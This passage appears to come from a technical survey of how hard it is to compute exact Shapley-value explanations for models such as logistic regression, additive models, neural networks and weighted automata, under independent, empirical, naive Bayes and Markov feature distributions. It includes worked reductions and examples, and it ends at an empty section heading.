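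The credit that x1 gets relative to x2 depends on which output is explained. It is 2 to 1 for the raw score s, 2.2 to 1 for the probability σ(s) and 5.5 to 1 for the decision. Multiplying the weights by ten changes no decision, and it multiplies the Shapley values for s by ten, so their proportions stay the same. The Shapley values for the probability move close to those for the decision, because a steep sigmoid is almost a step. With very small weights, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the Shapley values for the probability are nearly proportional to those for s.

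The raw score of a logistic regression is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Shapley values for the log-odds can therefore be computed exactly and quickly, and they may be good enough for many purposes. But they add up to a difference in log-odds, and applying the sigmoid function σ to each of them does not give the Shapley values for the probability.

### Counting partitions with a sigmoid

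Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that logistic regression is hard to explain exactly by a reduction from the problem of counting the subsets of whole numbers k1, …, kn that add up to c, where c is half the total. Deng and Papadimitriou used the same problem for the weighted majority game.

The reduction uses one feature per number, so that each input x stands for a subset S, the numbers whose features equal 1. The model is

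F(x) = σ(m · (sum of S − c − 1/2))

where m is a large whole number. This is a logistic regression with weights w_i = m·k_i and constant term w_0 = −m·c − m/2. The sum of S is a whole number, so the output is close to 0 if the sum is at most c, and close to 1 if it is at least c + 1.

Now pair each subset with its complement. If S adds up to c, so does its complement, and both outputs are close to 0. Otherwise one of the two adds up to at least c + 1 and the other to at most c − 1, so the two outputs add up to about 1. The total output over all inputs is therefore about the number of unequal pairs. Writing N for the number of subsets that add up to c, there are N/2 equal pairs out of 2^(n−1), which gives

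N ≈ 2^n − 2^(n+1) · E[F]

The 1/2 in the model is essential. Without it, the outputs for S and its complement would always add up to 1, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, and the average would be 1/2 whatever the numbers were.

For the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, c = 3. With m = 12, the model is σ(12·x1 + 12·x2 + 24·x3 + 24·x4 − 42), and its average output is 0.37515. The formula gives 16 − 32 · 0.37515 = 3.995, which rounds to the correct count of 4. With m = 1, the sigmoid rises too gradually to separate a sum of 3 from a sum of 4, so the formula gives 2.67, which rounds to 3.

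#### Irrational outputs

This model's outputs are irrational, so no solver can express them as fractions. The proof still works because N is a whole number. Van den Broeck and colleagues choose m large enough that the outputs of each pair add up to within ε = 1/2^(n+3) of 0 or 1. This confines N to an interval shorter than 1, which contains only one whole number.

A rounded value of E[F] is also enough to recover N. The sigmoid shifts the estimate of N by at most 2^n · ε = 1/8, so if E[F] is known to within 1/2^(n+3), N is still the whole number nearest to the estimate. By the efficiency property, E[F] is F(x) minus the sum of the scores, so a solver only has to compute each score to slightly more than n + 3 binary digits. The weights also stay short, because m = 2(n + 4) is large enough.

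Computing the scores of a logistic regression to this precision is therefore #P-hard under the uniform distribution, and so under product distributions in general. The same holds for naive Bayes classifiers, which Van den Broeck and colleagues treat as equivalent to logistic regression. But the proof needs more precision as n grows. When n is large, an estimate of E[F] to within 0.01 is too coarse to recover N, so the theorem does not rule out good approximations.

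### The hard threshold

A linear classifier F that outputs a class returns 1 if the weighted total w1·x1 + … + wn·xn reaches a threshold q, and 0 otherwise, so no irrational numbers arise. If the features are fair coin tosses, 2^n · E[F] is the number of subsets of the weights that add up to at least q. Subtracting the count for q + 1 from the count for q gives the number of subsets that add up to exactly q.

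With weights 1, 1, 2 and 2, for example, 10 subsets sum to at least 3 and 6 sum to at least 4, so 4 subsets sum to exactly 3. Counting the subsets that sum to a given number is #P-hard, so computing the Shapley values of a linear classifier's decision under the uniform distribution is also #P-hard.

### Why small weights are easy

These reductions work only if the weights can be very large. For small whole-number weights, we can find the average by dynamic programming, which builds a table by computing each row from the one before. The table below shows how many subsets of the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2 have each sum.

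| Numbers included | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

We get the next row by adding the current row to a copy of itself shifted right by the new number. The original row covers the subsets without that number, and the copy covers those with it. If feature j equals 1 with probability p_j, we multiply the original by 1 − p_j and the copy by p_j before adding them, so the table contains probabilities instead of counts.

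The last row gives the average of any function of the total, including a threshold and, apart from rounding, a sigmoid. Filling the table takes about n · W additions, where W is the sum of the weights. Because Shapley values and average outputs are equivalent to compute, a polynomial number of these averages is enough to find all the scores.

This does not contradict the hardness results, because a weight of one million adds only about 20 bits to the input but can add a million columns to the table. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the values of the weights, but not in their number of digits, is called pseudo-polynomial. For 40 features with weights of up to 100, the table has at most 4,001 columns, and one average takes about 160,000 additions. With twelve-digit weights, the table could have about 40 trillion columns, while the model has only about a trillion possible inputs,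 so listing every input would be quicker.

The weights of a trained model are rarely meaningful to twelve digits. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, suggest rounding a model's coefficients to make exact explanations feasible. Suppose a logistic regression has 100 yes-or-no features and weights between −5 and 5, rounded to three decimals. Its weighted sum then spans at most 500,000 steps of 0.001, so computing one average of the model's output takes around 50 million additions instead of going through all 10^30 possible inputs.

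The resulting scores are exact only for the rounded model. Rounding the weights changes the raw score by at most 100 · 0.0005 = 0.05, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so predicted probabilities change by at most 0.0125. With a hard threshold instead of a sigmoid, however, even a tiny change in the raw score can flip a decision.

### Additive models

The same contrast between numbers and classes holds for a much larger family. A generalized additive model replaces each product w_i · x_i with a function of one feature:

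F(x) = β_0 + β_1·f_1(x_1) + … + β_n·f_n(x_n)

The components f_i may be splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), small neural networks or sums of decision trees. To classify x, one compares F(x) with 0. Many people consider these models interpretable because one can plot each component separately.

With independent features, the formula for linear models carries over to the numerical output:

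φ(i) = β_i · (f_i(x_i) − E[f_i])

(Bassan and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of 1/n. This is a slip, because the coalition weights already add up to 1, and the extra factor would make the scores add up to only 1/n of F(x) − E[F].) If an applicant's debt bracket adds 0, 3 or 5 points with probabilities 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5, it adds 1.9 points on average. An applicant in the 5-point bracket therefore gets a score of 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 for debt, regardless of the rest of the model.

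The remaining step is to average n functions of one feature each. If every feature has a short list of possible values, this takes polynomial time for any type of component. Bassan and colleagues show that it also takes polynomial time for splines over long or continuous ranges if the distribution is easy to sum or integrate.

For class labels, they find that computing Shapley values is #P-hard with every type of component they consider, again assuming independent features. Dynamic programming also helps here if each feature has few possible values and the components take small whole-number values. Each new row of the table is the sum of several shifted copies of the previous row, one for each value of the new feature.

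#### An easier explanation of the same label

The hardness for class labels is specific to the Shapley value. Bassan and colleagues also study the minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class however the other features change. For a linear classifier, one can find it by fixing features one at a time, starting with those that could otherwise pull the total furthest towards the other class.

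In the loan rule, approval requires 2·x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 3. For the applicant (1,1,1), fixing x1 alone guarantees a total of only 2, but fixing x1 and x2 guarantees 3, so {x1, x2} is a minimum sufficient reason. Finding such a reason requires only the lowest possible total, which is easy to compute because each feature can be minimised separately. A Shapley value depends on how often the total reaches the threshold, so computing it requires counting the combinations of feature values that reach it.

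#### When one component is already hard

If a feature has a long range of values and its component is a neural network, even the numerical output can be #P-hard to explain. The networks in question use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Bassan and colleagues rely on the fact that such a network can unpack a number into its binary digits. For a whole number x from 0 to 7, for instance, the leading digit is

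ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(x − 4)

which is 1 if x is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 4 times this digit from x leaves a number from 0 to 3, and the network can continue in the same way. Later layers can then apply any Boolean formula to the digits.

Applying the loan rule to the three binary digits of x gives output 1 for x = 5 (101), 6 (110) and 7 (111). If x is uniform, the average output is 3/8. With a single feature, the only coalition is the empty one, so the Shapley value is F(x) − E[F], or 5/8 for x = 7. For a formula with n variables, the same construction has one feature with 2^n possible values, and the number of satisfying assignments can be computed from its score. Computing the score is therefore #P-hard, even though it involves only one marginal contribution.

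Bassan and colleagues list sums of trees as equally hard in this setting, which is difficult to reconcile with their definition. Trees that compare a single feature with thresholds have a constant output between consecutive thresholds, and there are no more thresholds than nodes in the trees. The average is therefore a short sum with one term per interval, and it is easy to compute if the interval probabilities are easy to compute.

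### From one neuron to a network

A single sigmoid neuron applies the sigmoid function σ to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a logistic regression model. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that computing exact Shapley values is therefore #P-hard for sigmoid networks under product distributions.

For ReLU networks, two hidden neurons are enough. If the weights and the threshold q are whole numbers, and t is the weighted total of the features, then

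ReLU(t − q + 1) − ReLU(t − q)

equals 1 if t ≥ q and 0 otherwise. This small network computes the same function as a linear classifier, so its scores are #P-hard under the uniform distribution. Its output is a number, but the difficulty remains because the network has the threshold built in.

Small weights do not make larger ReLU networks easy. The loan rule is also the network

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x1) − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3))

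Each inner ReLU is 1 if a clause of the rule is false and 0 if it is true, and the outer one is 1 only if no clause is false. Any monotone 2CNF formula can be turned into such a network, with one hidden neuron per clause and only weights of 0, 1 or −1. Computing Shapley scores for these formulas is #P-hard under the uniform distribution, so it is also #P-hard for the networks. Dynamic programming fails because the output no longer depends on a single total, so the table would need a separate dimension for every hidden neuron. Forests that vote are hard for a similar reason, even though each vote has a weight of only 1.

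#### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing interventional Shapley values is NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks whose final output is 0 or 1, even when the input symbols are independent and uniformly distributed.

The reduction starts from the closest string problem, which is NP-hard. Given several binary strings of equal length and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some string differs from each of them in at most k positions. The reduction builds a network that counts the differences between its input and each given string, and outputs 1 exactly when no count exceeds k. By efficiency, the sum of the scores determines the fraction of inputs with output 1, which is positive exactly when a suitable string exists.

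A simpler network in the same paper is a chain of neurons, each of which passes its number to the next at every step. At step j, neuron j + 1 receives the running total and adds w_j if the symbol is 1. After n steps, the last neuron holds the weighted total of the whole sequence, and the output compares it with a threshold. This network computes a linear classifier, so computing the scores is #P-hard, not just NP-hard, under the same uniform distribution.

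### Why cheap coalition values do not help

In all these cases, even v(empty) is hard to compute, because it is the average output. With the baseline value function, each v(S) requires only one evaluation of the model, but the Shapley value still combines exponentially many of these values. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is hard for the same reason, although checking any one assignment is easy.

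Suppose a linear classifier has positive weights, and every feature is 1 in the instance and 0 in the reference input. Then v(S) is 1 if the weights of the features in S add up to at least the threshold, and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted majority game, whose Shapley value Deng and Papadimitriou proved #P-hard to compute. Their proof therefore covers linear classifiers with one reference input and the ReLU networks that compute them, and it involves no distribution over the features.

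The scores in such a game can differ greatly from the weights. Suppose four features have weights 6, 6, 6 and 1. If the threshold is 13, any three features reach it and no two do, so each feature scores 1/4, including the one with weight 1. If the threshold is 12, any two of the features with weight 6 reach it. The feature with weight 1 then never makes a difference, so it scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. If the game used the raw total instead of comparing it with a threshold, the scores would be 6, 6, 6 and 1 in both cases.

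A player who never makes a difference is called a dummy. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. If a player is not a dummy, the certificate is a coalition that wins with the player and loses without it. Marzouk and colleagues use this problem to study single reference inputs. Their chain of neurons reproduces the game exactly, and adding a player never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so a feature's score is 0 exactly when the corresponding player is a dummy. Even deciding whether a score is 0 is therefore coNP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks. Computing the score is #P-hard, by the older result on the game.

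A single sigmoid neuron needs a more careful argument because its output never reaches 0 or 1. Marzouk and colleagues make the sigmoid so steep that its output is at most ε for a losing coalition and at least 1 − ε for a winning one. Adding a dummy player, which never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, changes the output by at most ε, so its Shapley value is also at most ε. Any other player turns at least one losing coalition into a winning one, which adds at least 1 − 2ε times that coalition's Shapley weight to the player's value.

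For n features, the smallest weight in the formula is 1/C, where C is n times the largest binomial coefficient binom(n − 1, k). The two cases are therefore distinguishable if ε is less than 1/(C + 2). (The paper takes the change to be 1 − ε instead of 1 − 2ε, so its choice of ε, 1/(C + 1), is slightly too large.) For four features, C is 12, so any ε below 1/14 works. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the scores of a sigmoid neuron with one reference input unless P = coNP (equivalently, P = NP).

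## What happens when features depend on each other?

In the hardness results so far, the model encodes a counting problem. Under the conditional value function, the feature distribution can encode one instead, so Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that only returns one of its features.

### Credit for features the model ignores

Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2. Each feature is 1 with probability 1/2, and the two agree with probability 3/4. For the instance (1,1), conditioning on x2 = 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, so x2 gets credit when it is added before x1. This happens in half of the orderings, so x2 scores 1/2 · (3/4 − 1/2) = 1/8, and x1 scores 3/8. If the two features always agree, each scores 1/4, and we can't tell from the scores which one the model uses. Under the interventional value function, x2 would score 0 in both cases.

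Now let the model return x0, let there be n other features, and let every feature be 1 in the instance. Once x0 is known, the output is 1. If only the features in S are known, the value is the probability that x0 = 1 given those features. The score of x0 is therefore

φ(x0) = 1 − Σ w(S) · P(x0 = 1 | x_S = 1), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)!

where S runs over all 2^n coalitions of the other features. The model plays no further part, and what is left is a weighted average of conditional probabilities. Whether one can compute it quickly depends on the distribution alone.

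### Naive Bayes distributions

In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature x0 influences all the others, and the others are independent of each other once x0 is known. For loan applicants, x0 might be a steady income, with savings, home ownership and payment history each depending on it. (The naive Bayes classifiers mentioned earlier are models. Here, naive Bayes describes the data.)

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that under such distributions it is NP-hard to decide whether the score of x0 exceeds a given threshold, even for the model that returns x0. The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Let r_i be the probability that feature i is 1 when x0 = 1, divided by the probability that it is 1 when x0 = 0. Learning that feature i is 1 multiplies the odds of x0 = 1 by r_i, so it adds log r_i to the log-odds. If w_0 is the log-odds before anything is known, then

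P(x0 = 1 | x_S = 1) = σ(w_0 + Σ log r_i), summed over the features i in S

For a trivial model, the value of a coalition S is the output of a logistic regression on the input with ones for the features in S and zeros elsewhere. The average of a logistic regression's outputs is hard to compute.

The reduction is therefore close to the one for logistic regression. It starts from the decision version of the same problem, which is to decide whether some subset of the whole numbers k1, …, kn, with total 2c, adds up to c. If r_i = e^(m·k_i), the initial odds are e^(−mc − m/2), and m is large, the conditional probabilities become the outputs of the earlier model.

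As before, the probabilities for a subset and its complement add up to about 0 if the subset adds up to c, and to about 1 otherwise. The two also have equal Shapley weights, because |S|! (n − |S|)! stays the same when |S| and n − |S| trade places. This gives

φ(x0) ≈ 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ w(S), summed over the subsets S that add up to c

so the score is noticeably above 1/2 exactly when a solution exists. For the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, there are four solutions of two elements each, with weight 2! · 2!/5! = 1/30, so the score is 1/2 + 1/15, or about 0.567. The numbers 1, 1, 1, 5 have no solution, and the score is about 0.5.

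The score also gives the number of solutions when they all have the same size, because they then share one weight w and their number is (2φ(x0) − 1)/w. In the example, this is 2/15 · 30 = 4. All solutions have the same size in Deng and Papadimitriou's version of the counting problem, so computing the score is #P-hard, not just NP-hard.

One weakness of the proof is that its probabilities can take too many digits to write out. If k_i is a million, writing a probability as small as e^(−m·k_i) as an ordinary fraction takes more than a million binary digits. The reduction therefore runs in polynomial time only if the input can store probabilities as exponents, much as a logistic regression stores its weights. Restricting k_i to small values would not fix the proof, because the partition problem is easy when the numbers are small.

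Each conditional probability is easy to compute here, since it takes at most a few multiplications per known feature. The score is still hard to compute because it depends on how many of the 2^n coalitions have probabilities close to 1, and those probabilities can all be different.

#### Which other distributions and models inherit the result

Many richer families of distributions contain naive Bayes, and Van den Broeck and colleagues list several to which the hardness carries over:

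- Bayesian networks, which give each feature a probability table that depends on its parents in a graph, even if the graph has bounded treewidth;
- Markov networks and factor graphs, which multiply local factors that each involve a few features;
- decomposable probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution from sums and products.

The model class only has to contain one model that depends on x0 alone, as linear regression, decision trees and logistic regression all do. For example, a logistic regression with weight 1 on x0 and weight 0 elsewhere outputs 0.5 when x0 is 0 and 0.731 when x0 is 1. By linearity, its Shapley scores are 0.231 times those of the model that returns x0.

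Hiding the common cause makes no difference. If we add a feature that always equals x0, have the model return that feature, and leave x0 out of the explanation, the scores stay the same.

### Using a dataset as the distribution

In practice, the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. One simple option is the empirical distribution, where the value of a coalition is the average output over the rows that match the instance on that coalition. Both this value and the overall average can be computed in one pass over the data. If the features were independent, being able to compute the overall average efficiently would guarantee that Shapley values could be computed efficiently too, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them under the empirical distribution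 is #P-hard.

For example, take the model that returns x1, the instance (1,1,1) and this dataset:

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only row 1 has output 1, so a coalition that ℓ rows match, including row 1, has value 1/ℓ.

| Coalition | Matching rows | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {x2} | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
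| {x3} | 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| {x2, x3} | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 11/18, so x1 scores 7/18. The other two features score 5/36 each, although the model ignores them.

With many features, there are too many coalitions to list, but it is enough to know a(ℓ,k), the number of k-feature coalitions with exactly ℓ matching rows. Finding these numbers is a counting problem about a Boolean formula.

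#### One clause for each zero

The formula has a variable U_i for each row and a variable V_j for each column. For each zero in the data, say in row i and column j, it has a clause U_i OR V_j. The example has four zeros, so its formula is

(U2 OR V1) AND (U2 OR V3) AND (U3 OR V1) AND (U3 OR V2)

Each assignment selects the rows with U_i = 0 and the columns with V_j = 0. Some clause is false exactly when a selected row has a zero in a selected column, so the formula is true exactly when every selected row matches the coalition formed by the selected columns. If ℓ rows match a coalition, each of their 2^ℓ subsets gives one satisfying assignment for that coalition.

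The coalitions in the example leave out x1, so we set V1 = 1, which leaves (U2 OR V3) AND (U3 OR V2). The table of coalitions gives 8 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 18 satisfying assignments. Counting directly gives the same total, because each clause has three satisfying settings and U1 can be 0 or 1, so there are 3 · 3 · 2 = 18.

#### From the formula to the scores

Suppose a solver can compute the probability that such a formula is true when its variables are independent. Let each U_i be 1 with probability 1/(1 + u) and each V_j with probability 1/(1 + v). For m rows and n columns besides the scored one, multiplying the solver's answer by (1 + u)^m (1 + v)^n gives

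Σ a(ℓ,k) · (1 + u)^ℓ · v^k

In the example, this is (1 + u)³ + 2(1 + u)²v + (1 + u)v². There are (m + 1)(n + 1) unknown numbers a(ℓ,k), and two-variable interpolation determines them from the same number of suitable choices of u and v. Dividing each a(ℓ,k) by ℓ and applying the Shapley weights gives the 11/18 found above.

Other models reduce to this case by linearity, because any model's outputs on the data are a weighted sum of functions that are 1 on a single row. If that row has zeros, the solver sets V_j = 1 for those columns, since a coalition containing them doesn't match the row. For coalitions that include the scored feature, it sets U_i = 1 for every row in which that feature is 0. (The printed proof names the wrong rows at one point and the wrong value of U_i at another.)

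#### From the scores to the formula

The hardness proof must go in the opposite direction, using a Shapley solver to count the satisfying assignments of formulas of this kind. Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that this counting problem is #P-hard.

The formula (U2 OR V3) AND (U3 OR V2), without U1, has a data matrix with rows (1,0) and (0,1) in columns x2 and x3. We then add some rows of ones at the top and a column x1 that is 1 only in the first added row. Adding just one row gives the 3-by-3 dataset above.

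If g rows are added, a coalition that matches ℓ of the original rows has value 1/(ℓ + g). For the coalitions of one feature, the values add up to 1 when g = 1, to 2/3 when g = 2 and to 1/2 when g = 3. Writing a_ℓ for the number of these coalitions that match ℓ original rows, we get

a_0 + a_1/2 + a_2/3 = 1

a_0/2 + a_1/3 + a_2/4 = 2/3

a_0/3 + a_1/4 + a_2/5 = 1/2

The solution is a_1 = 2 and a_0 = a_2 = 0, so each single feature matches one original row. The same method shows that the empty coalition matches two rows and the full coalition matches none, so the formula has 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 satisfying assignments.

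However, the Shapley solver returns one weighted total over coalitions of all sizes, while these equations need a separate total for each size. The proof also changes the number of columns to separate the totals by size.

The computation is hard only when the dataset has many rows as well as many features. With few rows, an algorithm can go through sets of rows instead of coalitions of features. A dataset of 20 rows has only about a million such sets, however many features it has.

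### Coalitions that match no row

If the instance is a row of the dataset, every coalition matches at least that row, but a new instance may have coalitions that match no rows, which leaves their average output undefined. Van den Broeck and colleagues follow the convention that such a coalition has value 0.

The convention can change the scores greatly. Suppose we delete row 1 from the example and still explain (1,1,1). No remaining row has x1 = 1, so the average output is 0. Every coalition with x1 also gets the value 0, because it matches no row. All three scores are then 0, even though the model's output on this instance is 1. The scores no longer add up to F(x) − E[F], because the value of the full coalition is 0 instead of F(x).

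The published hardness proof relies on this convention. To separate the coalition sizes, it pads the dataset with columns that are 1 in every row and columns that are 0 in every row, while the instance has a 1 in all of them. Any coalition that contains an all-zero column matches no row. (With z such columns, the score of x1 is 1/(z + 1) minus the weighted average of the coalition values. The paper has 1 in place of 1/(z + 1), but this is easy to correct.)

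We can avoid the convention by copying columns, in the same way as Kara and colleagues replace a variable by an OR of new ones. Give every column except x1 a total of c identical copies. Knowing any one copy is as good as knowing them all. If the features arrive at random times, a column has at least one copy present at time t with probability 1 − (1 − t)^c. Let v_k be the sum of the values of all coalitions of k original columns. The score of x1 is then

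1 − Σ v_k · ∫ (1 − (1 − t)^c)^k · (1 − t)^(c(n−k)) dt

with t running from 0 to 1. In the example, this is 7/18 for one copy and 4/15 for two. Taking c = 1, …, n + 1 gives enough equations to find every v_k, and their matrix is invertible for the same reason as in the OR-substitution proof. The instance remains a row of the data throughout, so the problem is #P-hard whatever value one assigns to coalitions without a match.

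### Markov chains

Exact scores can still be computed efficiently under some kinds of dependence. One example is a Markov chain, where the features come in a fixed order and each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For this case, Marzouk and de la Higuera gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for exact conditional scores with dependent features.

Suppose x1 is a fair coin toss, and x2 and x3 each agree with the feature before them with probability 3/4. The model returns x3, and the instance is (1,1,1). Given only x2 = 1, the probability that x3 = 1 is 3/4. Given only x1 = 1, it is 5/8. Given both, it is still 3/4, because x1 adds no information about x3 once x2 is known. The Shapley values are 1/24 for x1, 5/48 for x2 and 17/48 for x3.

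In a longer chain whose model returns the last feature, the value of a coalition of earlier features depends only on its latest member, so we can group the coalitions by size and latest member. With 30 features, this replaces more than 500 million coalitions with fewer than 900 groups. The general algorithm extends this idea to any model that is a weighted automaton.

#### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton reads a sequence of symbols and outputs a number. It consists of a starting row vector α, a square matrix A_s for each symbol s and a final column vector β. Its output on the sequence s1, …, sn is

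α · A_s1 · A_s2 · … · A_sn · β

The automaton's size is the length of α. For example, an automaton of size 2 can count the ones in a binary sequence. It starts with the vector (1, 0). The matrix for 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and the matrix for 1 has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (1, c) into (1, c + 1). The final vector picks out the second entry, which is the count. Ordinary finite automata, which accept or reject a sequence, are a special case.

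#### The construction

We can write a coalition as a pattern, with # for each unknown feature. For the instance (1,1,1), the coalition {x2} is #1#. The value of a pattern p is the sum, over all inputs z that match p, of

F(z) · P(z) / P(p)

where P(p) is the probability that a random input matches p. Grouping coalitions by size gives the score

φ(i) = Σ (1/s) · average of [v(S) − v(S without i)]

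where s runs from 1 to n and the average covers all coalitions S of size s. (The weights in the paper's version of this formula are slightly off.)

The model F is already an automaton, and Marzouk and de la Higuera build automata for the other parts of the Shapley value computation. The automaton for P(z) stores the previous symbol in its state and multiplies by one transition probability at each step. Others check whether the input matches the pattern and count the unknown features.

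The difficult ingredient is 1/P(p), because dividing by the output of an automaton does not generally give another automaton. In a Markov chain, however, P(p) is a product with one factor for each known feature, namely its probability given the latest known feature before it. For the pattern 1#1#1, this gives

1/P(p) = 1/P(x1 = 1) · 1/P(x3 = 1 | x1 = 1) · 1/P(x5 = 1 | x3 = 1)

An automaton can multiply these factors as it reads the pattern if it tracks the current position, the position of the latest known feature, and that feature's value. The proof assumes that all transition probabilities are positive, so every pattern has positive probability and every coalition has a match.

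It remains to multiply the automata and add up the results. Two automata combine into one that outputs the product of their outputs, and its matrices contain every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. To sum an automaton's output over all sequences of length n, one adds up its matrices and raises the total to the nth power:

α · (Σ A_s)^n · β

Multiplying out the power gives one term for each sequence, so n matrix multiplications do the work of an exponentially long sum.

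Following the recipe literally would be slow. With 30 binary features, the combined matrices have more than 250 million rows, even without the model. But most of those rows are redundant, because several of the automata store the same position. A single left-to-right pass that stores the position once needs only about 2,000 numbers at each step, times the size of the model.

#### Formulas and decision trees

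A disjoint DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, called terms, in which no two terms are ever true together. Each term is a pattern that a small automaton can check. Because at most one term is true at a time, adding the automata's outputs gives the OR. Decision trees convert into such formulas in polynomial time, with one term for each path that ends in output 1, so their scores are tractable too.

The loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3) becomes (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3), with the patterns 11# and 101. Under the chain in the example, the scores for the instance (1,1,1) are 31/96 for income, 16/96 for collateral and 10/96 for a guarantor, compared with 44/96, 8/96 and 8/96 when the features are independent. Some of income's credit shifts to the other two features because both now carry information about income. Collateral gains more because it is next to income in the chain.

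### Why a chain is easy and a common cause is not

The dependency graph of a Markov chain is a path, and that of a naive Bayes distribution is a star centered on x0. Both graphs have treewidth 1, and single conditional probabilities are easy to compute for both distributions. But in a chain, a known feature makes everything before it irrelevant to everything after it, whereas under naive Bayes, each known feature adds evidence about x0, so the total evidence depends on the whole coalition.

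The division by P(p) shows the same difference. If x0 is unknown, the probability of a coalition's values under naive Bayes is

P(x0 = 1) · Π P(x_i = 1 | x0 = 1) + P(x0 = 0) · Π P(x_i = 1 | x0 = 0)

with both products over the features i in the coalition. An automaton of size 2 can compute this sum, but its reciprocal does not split into one factor per feature.

Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest that their method extends easily to chains in which each feature depends on the previous two or three, but this seems doubtful. Suppose each feature depends on the previous two, and x1 and x3 are known but x2 and x4 are not. Then x1 still carries information about x5, because x1 affects x2, which affects x4, which affects x5. Evidence from known features can accumulate through the unknown ones, as it does under naive Bayes, so remembering the last few known features is not enough.

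Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute under hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved chain generates the features. Marzouk and colleagues show that these models include independent, Markovian and empirical distributions, so the #P-hardness result for empirical distributions applies to them too. Unlike the naive Bayes proof, this argument doesn't need extremely small probabilities. The interventional value function avoids the difficulty because it never divides by P(p).

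Another way to make the computation tractable is to restrict the orders in which features arrive. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, study asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. Under naive Bayes, x0 then always arrives first, and the remaining features are independent given its value. They prove that asymmetric values are tractable under naive Bayes for exactly those families of models whose ordinary Shapley values are tractable with independent features. These families include decision trees.

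Asymmetric values measure something different from symmetric ones, though, and they require a causal graph. The arrows of a Bayesian network are not necessarily causal. If x1 causes x2 and the two always agree, the asymmetric values for a model that returns x1 are 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2, whereas the symmetric values are 1/4 each. The asymmetric values are the same for a model that returns x2, even though that model ignores x1.

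## How does the choice of value function change the difficulty?

Under the conditional value function, exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that only returns one of its features. The baseline and interventional value functions don't have this problem, because neither depends on what the known features imply about the unknown ones. Marzouk and colleagues compared all three on the same models and distributions. The table combines their results for single predictions with earlier proofs, some of which give stronger results.

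| Value function | Distribution | Decision trees, summed ensembles, linear regression, weighted automata | Voting ensembles, recurrent ReLU networks | Sigmoid networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | one reference input | polynomial | #P-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP |
| interventional | empirical | polynomial | #P-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP |
| interventional | independent | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
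| interventional | hidden Markov | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| conditional | independent | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| conditional | Markov chain | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| conditional | empirical or hidden Markov | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

The choice of value function matters most for the simple models in the first column of results. Under a hidden Markov distribution, computing their baseline and interventional scores takes polynomial time, while computing their conditional scores is #P-hard. For voting ensembles and neural networks, computing the scores is hard under all three value functions.

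Marzouk and colleagues list conditional scores on empirical data as NP-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved them #P-hard for every class of models that contains, for each feature, a model depending on that feature alone, which covers every column of the table. The older proof is also safer to rely on, because Marzouk and colleagues get hardness for voting ensembles on empirical data by treating naive Bayes distributions as a special case of empirical ones, and writing such a distribution as a dataset can take 2^n rows.

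Computing exact Shapley values for voting ensembles of decision trees has been proved NP-hard when the value function uses a single reference input. If the votes have weights, the problem is #P-hard. An ensemble can represent any weighted majority game by giving each player its own tree with a single test, and Deng and Papadimitriou showed that computing Shapley values for these games is #P-hard.

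### Hidden Markov distributions

A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another. At each step, its hidden state determines the probabilities of the next feature's values, and the model then moves at random to a new state. For a loan applicant, the state could be financial health, which nobody observes directly but which affects income, savings and payment history.

This large family includes Markov chains, where the hidden state is the latest feature's value, and naive Bayes distributions, where the hidden state is drawn at the start and never changes. It also includes the distribution of a dataset, if the state records all the values generated so far. For example, after 1, 0, the probability that the next value is 1 equals the share of rows starting with 1, 0 that continue with 1. Such a model needs at most one state for each combination of row and feature.

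The probability of a sequence under a hidden Markov model is a product with one matrix per symbol, so the model is a weighted automaton. This makes the interventional scores tractable.

### Combining the model, the distribution and the coalitions

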